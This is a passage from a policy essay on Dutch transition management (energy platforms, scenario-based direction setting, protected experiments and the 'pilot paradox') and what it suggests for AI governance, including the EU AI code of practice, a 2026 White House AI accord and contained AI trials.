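Loorbach contrasts the arena with the Dutch "polder model", in which organised interests negotiate until they can all accept a deal. The Netherlands went back to that model for energy after the transition programme ended. In 2013 the Social and Economic Council, an advisory body, brought together government at several levels, employers, unions, environmental groups and financial institutions at the government's request. Forty organisations signed the resulting Energy Agreement, according to de Gooyert, Rouwette and colleagues (2014), in *Energy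 Transition Dynamics*. They negotiated how to meet national targets, including raising the renewable share of energy from 4.7% to 16% by 2023.

A body of delegates has advantages. The people who must carry out the result have agreed to it, and those who stand to lose from it have had a chance to object. But delegates answer to their members, and they would find it hard to tell them that their industry should disappear. This is the main argument for choosing a small group of individuals instead. Loorbach adds that people in the regime will try to control an arena as far as they can, even while they pay for it, so the arena has to keep their control to a minimum.

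The small group has a weakness in that its organisers choose its members. Notermans and colleagues advise using existing networks because people in them already trust each other, but this tends to bring in people the organisers already know. They acknowledge the problem and recommend looking for marginalised voices and for gaps in the list. In Carnisse the team went further and started without a fixed group. It interviewed residents, joined in with a community garden and a community centre, and invited the people it met there to work on the future of the neighbourhood. This is much harder to do for a country, where it becomes a question of democratic legitimacy whether experts may choose a group to set the direction at all.

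Loorbach's solution is to start with a small group and widen it later. This order is sensible, but it gives newcomers limited influence. In his description, the 50 to 100 people who join at the tactical stage share the problem definition and long-term direction that the first group developed, and translate them to their own themes. He expects the vision to change only slightly even in the second round. The first fifteen people therefore have a lot of power, and widening the group later does little to correct a bad initial selection.

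### Who sat on the Dutch platforms

The Dutch energy platforms did the tactical work, though no proper arena had preceded them, and their membership followed neither model. Kemp and colleagues counted the seats on the six platforms that existed in 2007, classing people from municipalities, provinces, regional initiatives, a government agency and national advisory boards as "intermediaries".

| Platform | Business | Science | NGOs | Government | Intermediaries | Total |
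|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green resources | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| New gas | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Chain efficiency | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Sustainable mobility | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Sustainable electricity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Built environment | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| All six | 35 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 72 |
| Share of seats | 49% | 22% | 13% | 10% | 7% | |

Loorbach's model calls for equal representation of people from different backgrounds. Business had 35 seats, while an equal split would have given each group about 14. It was the largest group on three platforms and tied for largest on the other three. Its share ranged from 36% on the built environment platform to 63% on the mobility platform, which had no scientists. NGOs had nine seats, seven of them on the mobility and built environment platforms and none on electricity or chain efficiency.

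The count puts all companies in one business column, whether established or new. But Kemp and colleagues write that outsiders scarcely took part and that business and energy specialists from the regime dominated. They call this the main difference between the programme and their model. Since they designed the model and advised the government on it, they had little reason to exaggerate this.

The Taskforce Energy Transition was more senior but no more open. It had 17 members from private and public bodies, according to de Gooyert and colleagues, who cite Kern and Smith. The head of Shell Netherlands chaired it. Kemp and colleagues say it consisted mainly of regime players trying to defend their own interests. How far such members steered the programme towards those interests is a separate question of capture.

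Some of the missing groups had turned the ministry down. The Consumentenbond, the largest Dutch consumer organisation, declined an invitation to the platforms because it felt it did not know enough about energy innovation and transitions. It presumably knew something about what households pay for and put up with, and Kemp and colleagues found that the programme neglected this demand side of energy. Groups that speak for ordinary users may exclude themselves when technical knowledge seems to be required. Money for staff and briefings might have changed the Consumentenbond's decision.

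### How two AI bodies chose their members

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees those obligations, organised the drafting. In the summer of 2024 it invited anyone with a relevant interest to apply, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and rightsholders' organisations joined the opening meeting that September. The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Anka Reuel, who with Undheim had made the case for adaptive governance, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

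The experts published three drafts, then a final version in July 2025. The process took a little over nine months, about as long as a quick transition arena. The selection also resembled that of an arena, because the Office chose a few people for their expertise and independence and surrounded them with a much larger group. Here too, ordinary users could take part only through organisations with the staff to follow the process. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

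Legislators had already decided what developers of general-purpose models owed the public, and the experts worked out how developers could meet those obligations, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In a transition arena, they would instead have discussed what place such models should have in Europe in 2050. Companies were free not to sign the code, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

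Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had a much larger part in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then wrote the draft.

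The other signatories were the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. No researcher, campaign group or consumer body signed, so every signatory except the president came from business. Business held just under half the seats on the Dutch platforms, which their own designers thought were too close to business.

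The Accord is less than 400 words long. In it, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text leaves open whether these steps could later become law. Trump also spoke of naming about ten people to watch over the enterprise. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

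The companies met members of that task force on 3 December and agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

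The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and the companies are also supposed to keep their systems from hacking others unintentionally. These are all means, and the Accord sets no goal for AI itself, though its signatories had one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The companies were already pressing ahead, and no one taking part had the job of asking whether they should.

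## Setting a long-term direction and a set of paths

The Dutch energy programme had no proper arena to set its direction, so it took its direction from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Energy and society in 2050* (2000), a study that officials had finished in December 2000, before the programme began. The study was meant to show which investments in energy research, pipelines and grids would still make sense fifty years later.

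### Four worlds and their common elements

The officials had some confidence in long-term forecasts of what is physically possible, and they knew a good deal about how population and prosperity drive energy demand. They found institutions and people's values harder to predict. The two uncertainties they picked were whether people would judge the economy by quick gains or by its long-term effects on the world, and whether they would rely on global institutions or local networks. Combining these gave four "worlds", and the officials worked out which energy supply would suit each one, without asking how that world had come about.

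In the Free trade scenario, business booms, people worry little about the climate, and the Netherlands imports most of its electricity. In Ecology on a small scale, people distrust large systems and make their own power from sun, wind and biomass. In Isolation, trading blocs are hostile to each other, and the Dutch keep their natural gas as a strategic reserve. In Great solidarity, strong global bodies run a trade in emission rights. Dutch energy use in 2050 ranged across the scenarios from 2,000 petajoules a year in Ecology to 4,500 in Great solidarity, so a plan made for one could fail badly in another. The officials wanted a "least regret" strategy, one with the fewest drawbacks whatever happened.

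This led them to look for robust elements, features that appeared in all four worlds. Electricity use rose, the gas network stayed in use, buildings had efficient heating and cooling, and offshore wind became widespread. They also expected biomass (plant material and organic waste used for energy or as a raw material) to remain one of the most suitable renewable sources. The analysis was not fully consistent, since the conclusions count offshore wind as present in Ecology, but the description of energy in that world mentions only small wind turbines.

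The bigger difficulty is that an element can be robust without leading to a good future. The officials themselves judged that only the Great solidarity scenario solved the climate problem. The gas network was useful in every scenario, but in Free trade it could carry gas made from coal, while in Ecology it carried biogas and hydrogen. Backcasting would have started from a future that people wanted. Some readers of the draft asked why the ministry had not described a single ideal world, and it replied that it also needed to consider undesirable developments to get a complete picture of the risks. That was a good answer for a study of investment risk, but a weaker one once the same study had to supply the direction of a transition.

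Later Dutch planners handled this better. *The four future scenarios*, published by Gasunie, the company that runs the gas network, again describes four versions of 2050, but all four must be climate-neutral. A clean energy system therefore probably needs any element they share. Sorting scenarios this way is still normal practice. *Notitie energiesysteembeelden 2050* (2024), from the Dutch government agency RVO, compares recent scenarios and lists their robust elements, uncertainties and gaps.

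### From the main routes to the platforms' goals

The ministry based its main routes loosely on the robust elements. *Governance in the energy transition* (Loorbach, van der Brugge and Taanman) reports that four options held up in every scenario: biomass, natural gas, energy efficiency and wind. The first four routes were biomass, gas, efficiency and the Rijnmond region, which took the place of wind. *Innovation policy for the Dutch energy transition* (Loorbach and Kemp) describes a later list that dropped Rijnmond and added alternative motor fuels and sustainable electricity.

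The direction was a clean, affordable and secure energy supply, and "clean" mostly meant low in carbon. The ministry also hoped for new energy businesses, wanted to renew its own policymaking, and did not want Dutch demand for biomass to cause damage in developing countries. Officials compared this to a journey south whose travellers agree on the direction but not on the means of transport.

These goals had no numbers at first. The platforms later set targets that included halving carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, raising the yearly rate of energy saving from 1.5% to 2%, and reaching a 30% share for green energy by 2030. The Dutch government then told parliament that the energy supply of 2050 should be cleaner, smarter and more varied, again with 50% less carbon dioxide.

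Each platform then chose a goal for its theme and a set of paths to that goal. Kemp and colleagues list these goals and paths as they stood in 2007.

| Platform | Goal | Number of paths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas | Become the most sustainable gas country in Europe | 4 | Energy-efficient greenhouses; clean fossil fuels |
| Sustainable mobility | Halve greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles by 2015; cut those from all vehicles to a third by 2030 | 4 | Hybrid vehicles; biofuels |
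| Green resources | Replace 30% of the raw materials for energy with green ones by 2030 | 5 | Biomass imports; synthetic natural gas |
| Chain efficiency | Improve product chains by an extra 20–30% by 2030 | 8 | Precision farming; energy-efficient paper production |
| Sustainable electricity | Make the electricity supply more sustainable | 4 | Renewable sources; better use of electricity |
| Built environment | Speed up energy-saving programmes and stimulate innovation | 3 | Energy improvements to buildings; removal of institutional barriers |

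Participants in the biomass work used backcasting. They started from the 30% share for 2030 and broke it down by use: green sources would provide 60% of fuels, 25% of the raw materials for chemicals, 25% of those for electricity and 17% of those for heating. This let them identify the supplies and factories the country would need, which became paths such as importing biomass and growing more of it at home. Loorbach and Kemp describe three biomass paths, which together contained 30 technical and social options.

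The targets set a rough ambition for each date, without a worked-out route from one to the next. Industry, campaign groups, scientists and the ministry also agreed that biomass should supply 10–15% of electricity production and 15–20% of transport energy by 2020, and 20–40% of all primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or fuel) by 2050. If "fuels" in the 2030 list meant transport fuels, as the separate entries for heat and electricity suggest, their green share would have to triple or quadruple in the ten years after 2020. And if the country reached 30% in 2030, it could use less biomass in 2050 and still be within the range for that year.

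### Soft goals and accountability

Loorbach and Kemp say the ministry deliberately left its goals unquantified. Nobody could foresee oil prices or the progress of each technology over fifty years, and the ministry believed that a qualitative ambition would keep the process open to change. It also did not want to design a future alone and tie others to it, since it hoped that companies and campaign groups would recognise their own ambitions in the goals.

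The biomass discussions support this reasoning. Participants expected very different yields from different sources and disagreed about the best way to process them. A wide range, unlike a fixed figure, let them start working together before anyone had the evidence to settle these questions. The platform even brought together companies and environmental groups that had been opponents.

The drawback was that nobody had to meet the goals. Loorbach and Kemp call the 2020 figures "soft goals", which politicians were not supposed to use in judging the policy, so a minister who fell short of 10% would not have been held accountable. The goals without numbers were worse in this respect, because it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the Netherlands had failed to "make the electricity supply more sustainable".

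Whether a goal has a number and whether it is binding are separate choices. The biomass ambitions, for example, had numbers but were not binding. Even a non-binding number is useful because people can use it to measure how far they are from the goal. Transition management needs this information. In the preface to his thesis, Loorbach compares a transition to a journey with an unclear destination, on which the travellers should take small steps and regularly check whether they are getting closer. They cannot check this if the goal is described only in general terms.

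Loorbach's study of Dutch waste policy suggests that a goal can be abandoned if nothing supports it. The early vision gave priority to preventing waste, which was its least convenient part. Once waste became a matter of ordinary regulation, large plants and an opened market, policymakers dropped that priority, and by 2000 prevention came last in practice, after incineration, re-use and landfill. Loorbach still credits the vision with speeding up the move away from dumping.

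A reasonable compromise would be to give each goal a number, a date and a named person who must publicly explain any failure to meet it. Having to explain is a mild sanction and leaves room to change course, which the ministry was most worried about losing.

### The portfolio as a defence against lock-in

The Dutch backed many new technologies at once, through the platforms' 28 paths, to avoid lock-in to any one of them. Kemp and colleagues expected small trials to show which deserved more support. Brouwer, who ran the programme, called this "accelerated evolution", with the technologies selected through markets and politics.

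How well such a portfolio protects a country depends on what is in it. The participants discussed solar and wind energy but agreed that they were not innovative enough, at least for the first phases. This is defensible, since ordinary policy already aimed at sustainable electricity, and new money arguably does more good where there is no support yet. But the ministry's own study had found offshore wind in all four worlds, so the participants put novelty ahead of robustness and excluded technologies that were fairly close to working at scale. Renewable electricity got a platform only in 2006. Germany, which had simply paid people to build wind turbines and solar panels, more than doubled the renewable share of its electricity between 2000 and 2009.

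The second weakness was that the varied options were chosen by narrow criteria. Kemp and colleagues found a very strong focus on cutting carbon dioxide. The platforms' trials were mostly low-risk technical projects with that purpose, and few dealt with other goals such as security of supply. Biofuels were the only option for which anyone commissioned a large study of what "sustainable" should mean. A portfolio chosen like this can contain dozens of technologies that share a flaw that nobody measured. The taskforce relied on the single criterion of carbon when it proposed a coal-gasification plant and a nuclear plant as quick ways to cut emissions. The platforms disliked the idea, since neither plant had much to do with building a new system.

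Kemp and colleagues also admit that the portfolio may have been too broad, and that official paths can become ends in themselves once subsidies and regulations depend on them. Someone therefore has to be willing to close paths for a portfolio to prevent lock-in.

### An illustration for AI

The following is an invented AI equivalent for a country that uses a lot of AI but has no frontier developer. It copies the Dutch formula of clean, affordable and secure, but replaces "clean" with "safe".

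- Direction: by 2040, the AI that people depend on in hospitals, schools and public offices is safe, affordable and secure. Independent testers have checked it, every school and clinic can pay for it, and the service continues if any one supplier withdraws.
- First path: public bodies buy the best commercial models, on contracts that require outside testing and advance notice before the supplier changes the model.
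- Second path: the government runs its own service on openly published models, which are weaker but which it can inspect and keep unchanged for as long as it likes.
- Interim goal: by the end of 2030, nine out of ten public services that rely on AI have shown in a yearly drill that they can move to another supplier, or work without AI, within 30 days.

The interim goal comes from backcasting. If services are to survive the loss of a supplier in 2040, changing supplier has to be routine by the mid-2030s. The contracts that public bodies sign around 2030 must therefore allow it, and well before then, preferably in 2027, officials need a list of where they use AI. The goal favours neither path, and anyone can check whether a service has met it.

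Being able to change supplier would also pass a Dutch-style test against four scenarios, which combine fast or slow growth in what AI can do with control by a few companies or by many. It is useful in all four. The two paths are less robust. If one company pulls far ahead, it can refuse the contract terms on which the first path depends, and the public service on the second path may become too weak to be worth using. This is a reason to explore both. The drill has the same limitation as the Dutch carbon target, however, because a hospital could pass every year with AI that did nothing for its patients.

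Most people could probably accept this direction, but only because it avoids the two hardest questions. One is how fast capabilities should grow. If the group added that nobody may train a more capable model until independent testers can properly examine the present one, its members would probably disagree. Amodei and Pachocki have both argued for limits of roughly this kind, while the White House Accord left companies free to continue. A soft goal would not help, because an AI company that slows down voluntarily falls behind any rival that does not, whereas a Dutch company that explored biomass lost nothing if its neighbour explored gas. A limit on speed therefore has to be a number that binds everyone, but developers have not yet agreed on what to measure, and the country in the example could not enforce such a limit.

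The other question is who should benefit. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs asked this in 2000, when it checked each world for a fair division of the costs and benefits of energy. Only Great solidarity passed. The programme's direction kept only the word "affordable" from this test. That did limited harm in energy, since nearly everyone gains from cheap power. With AI, the gains and losses can easily fall on different people. A hospital that replaces its booking clerks with an affordable system has met the goal as written, although the clerks have lost their jobs. The direction would have to specify whether the savings go to more nursing, to lower taxes or to the staff who lose out. Employers, unions and finance ministries would give different answers, and a phrase like "AI that benefits everyone" would let them all sign without settling the question.

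## Designing a protected experiment whose results can be used

Transition management uses transition experiments to test proposed transition paths. In the AI illustration, nobody can tell whether hospitals could manage with a weaker, publicly run model until a hospital has worked with one for some months. These experiments draw on strategic niche management, an approach to supporting single innovations through their early years.

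### What protection is for

Kemp had worked on niches before he joined Rotmans's project. In *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), he, Schot and Hoogma noted that most cleaner technologies with the performance and price users want are not for sale. The ideas exist, but they take a long time to develop, and nobody knows how large the market or the benefit to society will be. A company that considers only its own returns will usually not develop them. The three researchers therefore proposed creating protected spaces, running experiments with real users inside them, and later removing the protection in a controlled way. They wanted both to speed up promising technologies and to find out whether those technologies were desirable, so an experiment can succeed by showing that people should drop the idea.

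In 2012 Adrian Smith, who had studied the Dutch programme with Florian Kern, and Rob Raven divided protection into shielding, nurturing and empowering. Shielding holds off the pressures that would kill a new technology, for instance through a subsidy or through customers who will pay more for a worse product because they believe in it. Under that protection, nurturing lets the people involved learn, build a network and settle on what they expect from the technology. Empowering prepares the technology to survive without protection. Its supporters can either make it good and cheap enough to compete under existing conditions, which Smith and Raven call "fit and conform", or get those conditions changed, which they call "stretch and transform". The second is harder because incumbents benefit from the existing conditions.

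These two strategies imply different ways to end protection. A technology that is meant to compete under existing conditions should lose its subsidy as its costs fall, and a government can publish the schedule in advance. If the conditions are the obstacle, protection can end once ordinary rules have the same effect. A group of Dutch companies and environmental organisations asked for such rules in a 2003 manifesto. Loorbach and Kemp report that they wanted a European market in emission rights with clear long-term ceilings and did not want the government to pick winners. With a price on carbon, each clean technology would need less separate support.

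Protection can end too early as well as too late. In 2002, Hoogma, Kemp, Schot and Bernhard Truffer reviewed a series of transport experiments and admitted that they had been too optimistic. The feedback through which a technology outgrows its niche was weaker than they had expected and took five years or more. A two-year grant will often end well before this feedback develops.

### Shelter, exemption and containment

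The kind of protection an experiment needs depends on the technology. A wind turbine in 1990 needed protection from the market because it lost money. A new kind of dike may need an exemption from rules that engineers wrote for older dikes. A medical chatbot needs containment to protect patients, meaning limits on how many people it can reach, where, for how long, and what it may do.

Energy experiments mainly needed shelter, but some also ran into rules. The government said that transition experiments could depart from existing regulations, though Loorbach and Kemp found the details unclear. It also opened a "front-runners desk" for companies stuck on permits or funding. According to *The Dutch energy transition approach* (Kemp, 2010), 69 companies approached the desk between January 2004 and March 2006, and it solved the problem in 59% of cases. Loorbach and colleagues note that the desk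 did much worse when parts of the government contradicted each other.

Containment hardly came up in Dutch energy, because a failure in a greenhouse stays there. *Pilots en hun doorwerking* (van Popering-Verkerk, Vreugdenhil et al., 2020), a report on climate-adaptation projects in Dordrecht, treats containment as part of any pilot, because a pilot's boundaries in space or time limit the risk. People also forgive a pilot for failing, so politicians find it easier to agree to one. According to the report, the word "pilot" has been devalued as a result, with officials using it to push through one-off exceptions that they never intend to repeat.

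For risky uses of AI, containment matters more than shelter, since the companies that sell the strongest models hardly need shelter. Most people who propose legal sandboxes for AI have exemption from rules in mind, which can work against containment because some of the rules that hinder newcomers exist to protect the public. Dutch public bodies met this conflict when they tested dikes built with local mud in the Eems-Dollard estuary, on the German border. *The Pilot Paradox in Practice*, a master's thesis (Temme, 2025), found that safety standards slowed them down and that exemptions took a lot of effort and high-level support. Yet the people who live behind a dike have good reason to want strict standards.

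Experiments with software are also harder to contain than experiments with dikes or greenhouses. A chatbot that advises 500 patients in one clinic mostly affects those patients. But a system that screens job applicants affects people who never agreed to take part, and an experiment with a model whose weights are public has no boundary. The experiment's designers therefore have to build the containment and check that it works.

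### What the Dutch paid for

The Dutch scheme for transition experiments, the *Unieke Kansen Regeling* or Unique Opportunities Scheme, started with 35 million euros. To qualify, an experiment had to be linked to an official path, give stakeholders an important role (people from outside business, according to Kemp) and have explicit learning goals. A smaller fund of 1.5 million euros paid for feasibility studies, at up to 50,000 euros each. The platforms' teams had collected 80 ideas before the money became available.

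By the end of 2007 the scheme had granted far more than its opening budget. Kemp gives the official figures for the scheme and for a parallel programme of demonstration projects, which supported new energy technology without the same entry conditions.

| Platform | Experiments | Subsidy (million euros) | Demonstration projects | Subsidy (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gas | 22 | 45.7 | 49 | 18.3 |
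| Chain efficiency | 7 | 42.1 | 16 | 9.4 |
| Sustainable mobility | 10 | 10.8 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Green resources | 5 | 12.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Greenhouses | 1 | 4.0 | 14 | 7.6 |
| Sustainable electricity | 2 | 2.0 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Built environment | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, 2004–07 | 48 | 118.3 | 96 | 41.9 |

Half of the 144 projects concerned gas. Gas and chain efficiency received about three-quarters of the money for the experiments themselves, while sustainable electricity received less than 2%, for two projects. Kemp counts 31 official paths by 2010, three more than in 2007, but the spending was much less varied than the paths.

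The heat company in Rotterdam, the *Warmtebedrijf*, shows what an experiment could look like. Factories in the port discharge warm water, and the plan was to pipe it to houses. Industrial companies, energy companies, housing corporations and local and regional governments set up the project together. They planned to start with 4,500 homes and hoped to serve up to half a million consumers by 2020. The total cost was 124 million euros, and the partners expected to earn back all but 27 million. The ministry covered 20 million of that and the city 7 million.

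This is a very pure form of shelter, because public money paid only for the part that the market would not. The project was also bolder in its organisation than in its technology. Piped hot water was nothing new, but the ministry and the city were creating a new public utility just after the Netherlands had liberalised its energy market. Presumably the partners had most to learn about who should own such a network, who carries the loss if a factory closes, and what tenants will accept. Those are good questions for an experiment, but a trial with 4,500 homes could not show whether the network could serve half a million consumers.

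Kemp's later article partly confirms the 2007 criticism that the trials were mostly low-risk and technical, with no plan for scaling up. Three of the platforms (mobility, buildings and chain efficiency) concentrated on introducing available technologies faster. Companies seem to have noticed the technical bias too. When the ministry consulted businesses and other stakeholders about its new approach, they asked for a better balance between technology and organisation, among other things.

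The funding helps to explain the caution. The subsidy covered about an eighth of the 958 million euros invested in the 48 experiments. Companies and other partners had to pay the rest, so they had reason to prefer projects that were likely to work. A government that wants riskier experiments has to pay a larger share or cover the losses from those that fail.

The entry conditions required each partner to write down what it wanted to learn, which is a better rule than most innovation subsidies have. But they did not require partners to say who outside the project would use the findings, or for which decision.

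Some ideas did spread. The greenhouse work began as one large experiment with 4 million euros of subsidy. Fourteen demonstration projects followed or ran alongside it, and in early 2008 the government supported 17 more projects for semi-closed greenhouses and similar systems. Because these projects were also subsidised, their number is weak evidence of what growers would have done with their own money. Later Dutch subsidies did more to advance technologies, or at least there is better evidence that they did. Dialogic, a research consultancy, evaluated four energy-innovation schemes for 2012–2021 and concluded that the funded projects moved through the innovation chain faster.

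Makers of bioplastics had products to sell, such as flowerpots, bags and pens made from plant material, but shops would not stock them. Regulations also kept them out of the compost because nobody could tell them from ordinary plastic. The companies formed an association, agreed on a logo and talked to the government, and within three years almost all municipalities accepted bioplastics in the compost. According to Loorbach and Kemp, no single company could have achieved this. Another technical trial would not have helped, because the obstacles were the regulations and the shops' refusal to stock the products.

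### Why successful pilots change so little

Water managers in the Netherlands run many pilots and have studied what becomes of them. *The pilot paradox* (Van Buuren, Vreugdenhil and colleagues, 2018), a chapter in the climate-governance collection *Beyond Experiments* (Turnheim, Kivimaa and Berkhout, 2018), compared six Dutch pilots in climate adaptation. The conditions that gave a pilot room to experiment and learn also seemed to be the main barriers to getting its results into policy. Most of the same researchers had described the problem a year earlier in *De Pilotparadox* (Breman, Vreugdenhil and colleagues, 2017), an article in a magazine read by civil engineers, where they quoted a saying from the research that "pilots never fail, but they also never scale."

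Van Popering-Verkerk and colleagues distinguish a pilot's internal success from its external success. A pilot succeeds internally if it works and its participants learn something, and externally if other projects or policies change because of it. They list five conditions that lead a pilot to succeed in one way but not the other.

The features that make an experiment easier to run can also make its results harder to use. Distance from the parent organisation lets people try things, but the organisation then has no place prepared for the results. Enthusiasts learn quickly, but the people left out will have to carry out whatever follows and may not accept it. Freedom from current policy protects the work when ministers change their minds, but it also produces findings that fit no existing policy. A small, clearly bounded task is easier to finish, but it may lack the complications that make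 the real problem hard. A special budget pays for things that no ordinary budget will cover afterwards.

The city of Zwolle ran into several of these at once. A small group of enthusiastic officials, with extra money, got a dike raised as part of road works and built a noise barrier that also holds back water, but the city's ordinary projects still took little account of climate change. In the east of the country, water boards and farmers' organisations experimented with water plans for individual farms. The participants came to trust each other, but that trust did not spread to their organisations, and outside the pilot the water board's standard procedure usually still applied. In Basel, a water company, a university and the authorities restored natural processes in an area that supplies drinking water. Both the ecology and the water quality improved, but the area was too small for the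 results to be extended, and the water company, which would have had to decide on extending them, had never really adopted the idea.

Temme's thesis describes how a team can get caught in the paradox even when it does everything right. The builders of the Broad Green Dike needed clay, which they planned to make by drying mud from the estuary. They could not get enough land because the plots had many private owners and farmers were worried. So they started a smaller pilot that dried the mud on an existing stretch of dike, which was already under public management. This clever solution kept the project going, but it depended on having a suitable public dike available, so a team elsewhere may not be able to copy it.

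This evidence consists of a handful of case studies, all about water and mostly by one group of researchers. The studies do not compare these pilots with differently designed ones, so they cannot show how much better a different design would do. The mechanism is still plausible well beyond water, for example when a company demonstrates an AI product in a hand-picked school, with free licences and an engineer in the building.

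Researchers disagree more about what spreading means than about the problem. "Scaling up" suggests that a small thing becomes large, like the Rotterdam heat network. Sengers, Turnheim and Berkhout (2020), in *Beyond experiments*, describe four routes. Others can repeat an experiment elsewhere, as the growers did. It can expand and settle into a permanent form. It can challenge how people see the problem and so change the rules, which is close to what the bioplastics companies did. Or its lessons and people can travel and take root elsewhere. They also point out that most experiments are projects with an end date, and that participants abandon them when the first funding runs out, politicians lose interest or the network falls apart. An organiser who knows which route to aim for can prepare for it, for example by writing a good manual for others to follow or by involving the person who can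 change a rule.

### Preparing for the decision

Breman and colleagues do not think the paradox can be eliminated, but they suggest ways to manage it. The first is to be honest about whether a pilot is meant to test an idea, carry out an existing policy or convince people. An AI supplier's pilot in a school is often meant to convince people, and an education ministry that mistakes it for a test will learn little. Alongside the small working group, they recommend a wider group, including critics and colleagues from other departments, that discusses from the start what could prevent the results from being used. Officials and politicians should commit beforehand to taking the outcome seriously, and evaluation should take place during the pilot, when it can still change something. GovernEUR and Deltares, two Dutch institutes that took part in the Dordrecht study, add in a flyer that organisers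 should reserve money for the follow-up as well as the pilot.

Kemp reports some useful questions from a workshop with managers of sustainable-transport projects. The managers had to say which social problem their project addressed, which vision it belonged to, and whether it was for demonstration or for learning. If it was for learning, they also had to say whether it taught them anything about markets, winning over the people they needed, or scaling up.

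One could apply all this to the publicly run model in the earlier illustration. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the model can draft discharge letters. A useful pilot would pick wards by lot, so that some reluctant doctors take part, and would rely on the hospital's own technical staff at the price the hospital would really pay. It would keep the same version of the model throughout, which a publicly run service makes possible. Before the start, the hospital board would write down how many serious errors it will tolerate, who decides afterwards, and by what date. This pilot would probably show worse results than one run in the keenest ward with extra support, but they would be easier to act on.

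However, the more tightly the organisers contain a risky system, the less the trial resembles ordinary use. If a doctor checks every letter during the trial, the hospital learns how the system performs with a careful doctor behind it, but not what happens two years later, when the doctors are used to the letters and no longer read them properly.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what a trial adds and why containment matters so much. A health ministry has to decide about a new use of AI that is harmful with probability 0.3 and otherwise safe. Full use is worth +20 if safe and −100 if harmful, and forbidding it is worth 0.

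If the ministry permits the use without a test, the expected value is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−100) = 14 − 30 = −16. A ministry without a trial should therefore forbid the use, even though it is probably safe.

Now suppose the ministry first runs a trial on 5% of users. The trial always gives the right answer, and its benefits and harms are proportional to its size.

- The trial itself is worth 5% of −16, which is −0.8.
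- If the use turns out to be safe, the ministry permits it for everyone and gains 20. This happens with probability 0.7, so it adds 14.
- If the use turns out to be harmful, the ministry forbids it, which adds 0.
- The total is −0.8 + 14 = +13.2.

The gain comes entirely from being able to say no in time.

In the third case the harm spreads beyond the trial as soon as the trial begins, for example because the system can be copied. A safe trial still yields only 5% of the benefit, which is +1, but a harmful one now does the full damage of −100. The trial is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100) = −29.3, and adding the 14 from later use gives −15.3. That is barely better than permitting the use untested and much worse than forbidding it, because the ministry learns that the use is harmful only after the damage is done.

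With these numbers, the trial beats a ban even if containment is imperfect, as long as a harmful use does less than 49 points of damage during the trial, or about half of the full harm. But that margin depends on the size of the full harm. If it were −1,000 instead of −100, even a perfectly contained trial on 5% of users would come out at −0.3.

The same sum applies to the pilot paradox. If the ministry runs the contained trial, the use proves safe, and nobody acts on the result, the 14-point gain never happens and only the −0.8 from the trial remains. A pilot whose results are certain to be ignored is therefore worse than no pilot, even before counting money and people's time.

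The model assumes that the ministry knows the probability of harm, which for a new use of AI is usually a guess. It adds up benefits and harms without considering who gets them, although the 5% in the trial bear a risk for everyone else's benefit and should at least have agreed to it. It ignores the benefits that the other 95% miss during the trial if the system is safe and useful. It also assumes that the ministry can still refuse after the trial, which may be harder once the supplier has hired staff and users have grown fond of the product.

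The least realistic assumption is that the trial never makes a mistake. If a harmful use passes the trial one time in four, the total drops from 13.2 to 5.7, and if it passes almost half the time, the trial is no better than a ban. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. Suppose a system seriously injures one user in 10,000, and the ministry tries it on 1,000 people. There is about a 90% chance that the trial shows no injuries, but the same system would seriously injure about a hundred people if a million used it.

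A larger trial would catch more of these cases but also expose more people to them. The usual approach is to expand in stages, as drug developers do, from a few dozen people to a few hundred and then to thousands, with a separate decision before each step. Someone also has to keep counting injuries after the last step.

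## Testing AI products under a regulator's supervision

Some governments already let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules, in contained trials called regulatory sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016 for financial technology, and that regulators have since tried the idea in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in one.

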